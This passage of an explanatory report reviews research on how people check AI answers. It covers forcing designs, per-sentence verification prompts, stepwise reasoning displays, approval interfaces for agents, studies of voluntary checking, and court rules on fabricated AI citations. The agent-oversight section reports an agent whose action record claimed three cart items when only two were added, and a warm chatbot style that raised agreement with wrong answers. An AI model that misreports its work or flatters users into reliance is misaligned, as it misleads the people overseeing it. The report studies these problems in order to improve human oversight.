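Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than those who had never seen its mistake. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

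Forcing did not raise average accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so forcing helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages and people might treat a more accurate AI differently, but it suggests that forcing suits tasks in which the AI is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

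People rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not rate the task as more difficult. The wait design also delays every suggestion by 30 seconds, including the correct ones. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by customer satisfaction could therefore pick one with which people catch fewer errors.

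The study's evidence is mixed on whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the suggestion was wrong, these people made the best complete replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it, while other people showed no significant gain. But both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, which was the first half of the task.

Most adults have some idea of which foods are high in carbohydrates, so they had something to compare with the AI's suggestion. Someone who first writes down that Marie Curie died in 1934 may question the AI's answer of 1936, but someone with no idea of the date has nothing to compare it with. Even a correct first answer may not be enough, since nearly everyone who guessed correctly in the Nobel laureate experiment by Lee and colleagues switched when all the AI's passages were wrong. Answering first probably works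 best when a disagreement leads the user to check a source.

### A prompt for every sentence

Thinking-box, a search interface from South Korea's KAIST Wonder Lab, interrupts people while they read. The lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes prompts that draw on a list of common hallucination patterns and encourage readers to verify an answer line by line. The tool doesn't judge whether a sentence is true. For the sentence about Curie's death, the reader might see a reminder that exact dates are a common type of error and a question about where to confirm this one.

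In a study of 16 people who each used more than one version, the prompts significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims. The prompts also took more time and mental effort than feedback from a second model that judged the answer. The lab's project page gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the gain justified the extra time. The lab also claims that Thinking-box fosters lasting habits of checking, but testing that would require a study that followed people after they stopped using it.

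Putting the same prompt on every sentence draws attention to the false date even when a detector would miss it and leave it looking safe. But the reader of the Curie answer must then consider four true claims to reach the false one. In an answer with 100 claims, one of them false, 99 prompts would be unnecessary, and many readers would presumably start to skip them.

### Reasoning that readers can step through

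An interface can also make an argument easier to check by breaking it into steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step. The students decided whether each solution was right and, if not, identified the faulty step.

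One group of students read the solution as ordinary text. The others saw a summary of the problem beside the solution, and each quantity had the same colour in both. Their solution appeared as highlighted text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph in which arrows connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it. Students could move through the highlighted text and the graph one step at a time.

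| Format (Zhou and colleagues) | Judged right or wrong correctly | Located the faulty step | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not take measurably longer to use, since the differences in time between individual formats could be due to chance.

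The second column is more informative than the first, because a student could have judged 90% of the solutions correctly, more than any group did, by marking them all as wrong without finding a single faulty step. Each student also saw only one right solution, so the experiment provides little evidence on false alarms. In ordinary use, where most solutions are right, a display that made people more suspicious could lead them to reject many good ones.

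Zhou and colleagues report an identical overall test result for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. This appears to be a mistake, because three different measures are very unlikely to give the same result. The separate comparisons with plain text have different values and support the main finding.

These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment in which a diagram of the model's reasoning reduced checking. What the displays contained may explain the difference. A student can check a multiplication using only the numbers on the screen, but a diagram of arguments about a medical treatment doesn't contain the outside evidence needed to test them. In either case, the displayed reasoning may not be how the model produced its answer.

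### Approving an agent's work

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a product on a website and ordering it. Some interfaces require the user to approve certain steps before the agent takes them. Magentic-UI lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts and asks for approval before any action that can't be undone. It also keeps a record of the agent's actions, with screenshots.

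In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company supervise an AI agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result despite the supervision. In another task, the record of the agent's actions listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The user believed it, but the cart contained only two.

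Requiring approval for every step would not solve this, because it would constantly interrupt people and they would still depend on the agent's description of each step. The participants already found the records long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. A green tick means the agent met a requirement, a yellow question mark means it is unknown whether it did, and a red cross means the evidence indicates that it did not.

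Twelve other people judged finished tasks with the old and new displays. They were right on 72.9% of tasks with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they correctly identified an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

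The green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The display based them on the agent's own reasoning, so an error in that reasoning could put a tick beside a requirement that had not been met. Some people also accepted wrong results because the plan seemed reasonable, although the mistake was in how the agent had carried it out.

The study shows that people can approve an agent's wrong result even when they review its work with plenty of evidence in front of them. It doesn't show how many errors compulsory approval prevents, because it did not compare work with and without it. An approval step for the Curie answer would be more useful if it displayed the sentence from her biography instead of a tick beside "date of death verified".

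### Who checks without being told to

In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne studied checking when it was optional. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

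Checking was largely a personal habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one website that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 people never visited one. People were less likely to visit such sites if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference.

This behaviour is far from optimal under the cost calculation. Many people checked every time, even though the bonus was only £0.10 per question, about half a minute of their pay. They may have checked more than usual because the search button was beside the answer and they knew the extension was recording them. The result is therefore better evidence of how much checking varies between people than of how often they check at home.

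Some participants used a chatbot that wrote in a warm style, with emojis and an enthusiastic opening. When the answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer, so it may have affected how they weighed the evidence rather than whether they looked for it. However, the effect on agreement was only moderately significant, and Yazan and colleagues tested many relationships.

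Visiting ordinary websites did not predict greater accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results, so a check could easily seem to confirm the chatbot's error. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot named a mosquito species, which a hurried search for the deadliest animal could well seem to support. For questions like this, the chance that a check catches an error may be far below the 80% assumed above.

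Consulting another AI tool predicted greater accuracy overall, but the relationship was significant only when the chatbot was right. A second AI may therefore have helped mainly by reassuring people about correct answers.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) avoids an artificial setting by using two public collections of real conversations. It analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. A language model sorted these replies into three groups: checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") and accepting, which meant carrying on without visible doubt.

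Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. People click on sources in search summaries much less often, but the figures measure different things, because typing "Are you sure?" takes little effort and sends the question back to the same model. Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged the answer in at least 70.6% of those replies. These highly sceptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks.

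The answers often contained little to inspect. About 32% appealed to research, experts or reports, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, though still large, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two thirds of the time and the collections had lost some links.

Chat records cannot show whether someone clicked a source, searched elsewhere or privately doubted an answer. If a user looked up the date of Curie's death, confirmed it and moved on, the record would show acceptance. If the user found an error and left without replying, the analysis would not include the exchange. The study also did not assess whether the answers were right, so a user who challenged an answer may have corrected an error or been mistaken. The 28.7% therefore does not measure how many answers people verify or how appropriately they rely on them.

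### A duty to check court filings

Some professions require people to check a language model's answers. Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court documents that cite cases invented by a language model. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, an American court sanctioned the lawyers responsible.

Florida's Supreme Court responded to this problem by amending the state's court rules. Anyone who signs a court filing must now certify that every legal authority in it exists and that the citations are accurate, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026). Signers who don't comply may face sanctions. The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and also covers people who represent themselves, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026).

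To certify this honestly, a signer has to find each case in a reliable legal database and check its name, court, date and any quotation against the filing. The signer should also read the relevant passage, because a real case may not support the argument that cites it. Reading a case can take much longer than confirming that it exists, which may take only a minute.

Other courts have different rules for checking filings prepared with AI. New York's state courts have allowed lawyers to use AI without disclosing it since 1 June 2026, but require them to verify independently that a filing contains no fabricated material, according to LexBlog (2026). Under the chief judge's instructions in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, anyone who uses generative AI must name the tool and certify that a person has checked every part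 it drafted. An order of 2 April from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2026) also requires an AI certification. The court may strike a filing that doesn't comply without considering its substance, and repeated failures can lead the court to dismiss the claims.

Florida's state rule applies to every filing, so it doesn't depend on anyone admitting they used AI. It also replaced local orders in the state's circuit courts that required separate disclosures or certifications. A disclosure rule helps judges identify which filings deserve a closer look, but a lawyer can avoid that attention by hiding their use of AI.

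Sanctions give the signer more reason to check by making them bear some of the loss that a false citation causes to the court and the other side. If 1% of citations are false and a three-minute check catches 95% of these, checking is worthwhile when the signer would lose the equivalent of more than about 5.3 hours of work for each false citation. If the court notices only half of the false citations that reach it, the penalty for each one it notices must be twice as large. The loss from a struck filing or a dismissed case could easily exceed that, so a lawyer who doesn't check has probably underestimated the chance of an error or of getting caught.

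The evidence on whether these rules work is indirect and not encouraging. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that lawyers kept getting into trouble for fake citations while more judges began requiring certifications. National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) describes recent sanctions for invented cases and for real citations that did not support the argument.

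A federal court in Texas had required people without a lawyer to verify AI-generated content. In October 2025 it extended this duty to everyone who files a document, after seeing more filings with AI-generated content that nobody had properly checked, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The increase doesn't prove that the narrower rule failed, because licensed lawyers may have been responsible for many of the new cases, and careless filings can increase as more people use AI, even if a larger share of them check.

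The new rules may also add little to existing duties. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already makes lawyers responsible for the legal and factual basis of what they file, and UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* notes that many court orders on AI refer to it. A certification reminds lawyers of this responsibility just before they file, but they can sign it without opening any of the cases they cite. A requirement to attach the cited page of each case would be harder to satisfy without checking the cases, though it would also take more time on filings that contain no errors.
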